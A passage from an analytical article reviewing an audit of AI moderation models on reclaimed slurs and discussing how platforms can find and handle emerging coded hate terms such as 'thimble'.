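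The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority label. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, and both needed a longer prompt with definitions. Results were worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities.

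Some systems also failed to follow their own policies. LlamaGuard 3's hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a reclaimed slur within a group doesn't fit that description, but the model often flagged it, usually as hate. WildGuard flagged every post with a reclaimed slur, though its developers designed it mainly for requests to AI models, not social media posts.

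The longer prompt, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use, raised the F-score for reclaimed posts by 0.11 to 0.27 in four systems and lowered it in two others, Llama 3 and WildChat. The remaining two, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, couldn't use it. The models' explanations also began to repeat words from the prompt, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", regardless of the slur. An explanation that quotes the policy is therefore weak evidence that the model applied it correctly.

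The closest test of a simple policy edit used ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F-score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, about twice the 0.06 drop for derogatory ones. The edit may therefore have helped the model a little in telling the two uses apart, though Chance and Chang describe the drop as uniform and say it didn't help with this. The edit also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

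The effect of definitions in the audit is probably hard to judge for another reason. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but only the longer prompt told the models this, so some of the improvement may have come from that assumption. Almost half of the posts were also difficult by design, because they came from DynaHate. The audit also reports written explanations from Omni-Moderation, although OpenAI's guide describes a service that returns only scores and flags, so that system's results are hard to interpret.

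GPT-4o and the other models were also well behind the best available by November 2026, and the audit didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard or a library of examples. Newer models might follow definitions better, but no model can determine who wrote a post from its text alone, and the right label for a reclaimed slur often depends on who wrote it. A platform would have to supply that information or leave such posts to human reviewers.

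The definitions in a prompt are static only until someone edits them, which limits Chance and Chang's further argument that static definitions can't keep up with changing words.

### Someone has to notice the word

An edit shortens only the last part of the delay, which consists of

time to notice the word + time to decide what it means + time to update the filter

Suppose a platform takes ten days to notice "thimble", one day to agree on a definition and two days to retrain its filter. If it edits a policy in an hour instead of retraining, the total falls from 13 days to just over 11. For a platform like this, finding new words faster would help more than updating the filter faster.

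Software can help find new coded terms. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that collects posts containing known antisemitic expressions and looks for other expressions typical of those posts. The method then removes those that clearly refer to Jewish topics, leaving possible coded terms for people to check. It could find "thimble" if people used the word alongside older insults, but not if they always used it alone.

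*Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) treats finding new coded terms as a separate task. One of its prompts asks a language model whether a post contains coded political language. A model trained only on the sewing sense of "thimble" would probably miss a post that uses the word as code.

People who know the community have to decide what a word means, and they may disagree. Neumann and colleagues point out that a word's meaning can vary between communities, and that language models interpret it based on past usage. If "thimble" is an insult in one forum and a hobby in another, the platform needs either a definition that distinguishes the two uses or a separate policy for each forum.

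The platform then has to measure the edit's effect on labelled posts that contain the word. Suppose it tests 100 insults and 100 harmless posts with "thimble". The old policy catches 5 of the insults and flags none of the harmless posts, while the new one catches 80 and flags 15. If a million posts include 300 of each kind, the edit will catch about 225 more insults and flag 45 more harmless posts. The platform should keep these test posts and rerun them whenever the model's provider releases a new version, because the same policy may lead to different decisions.
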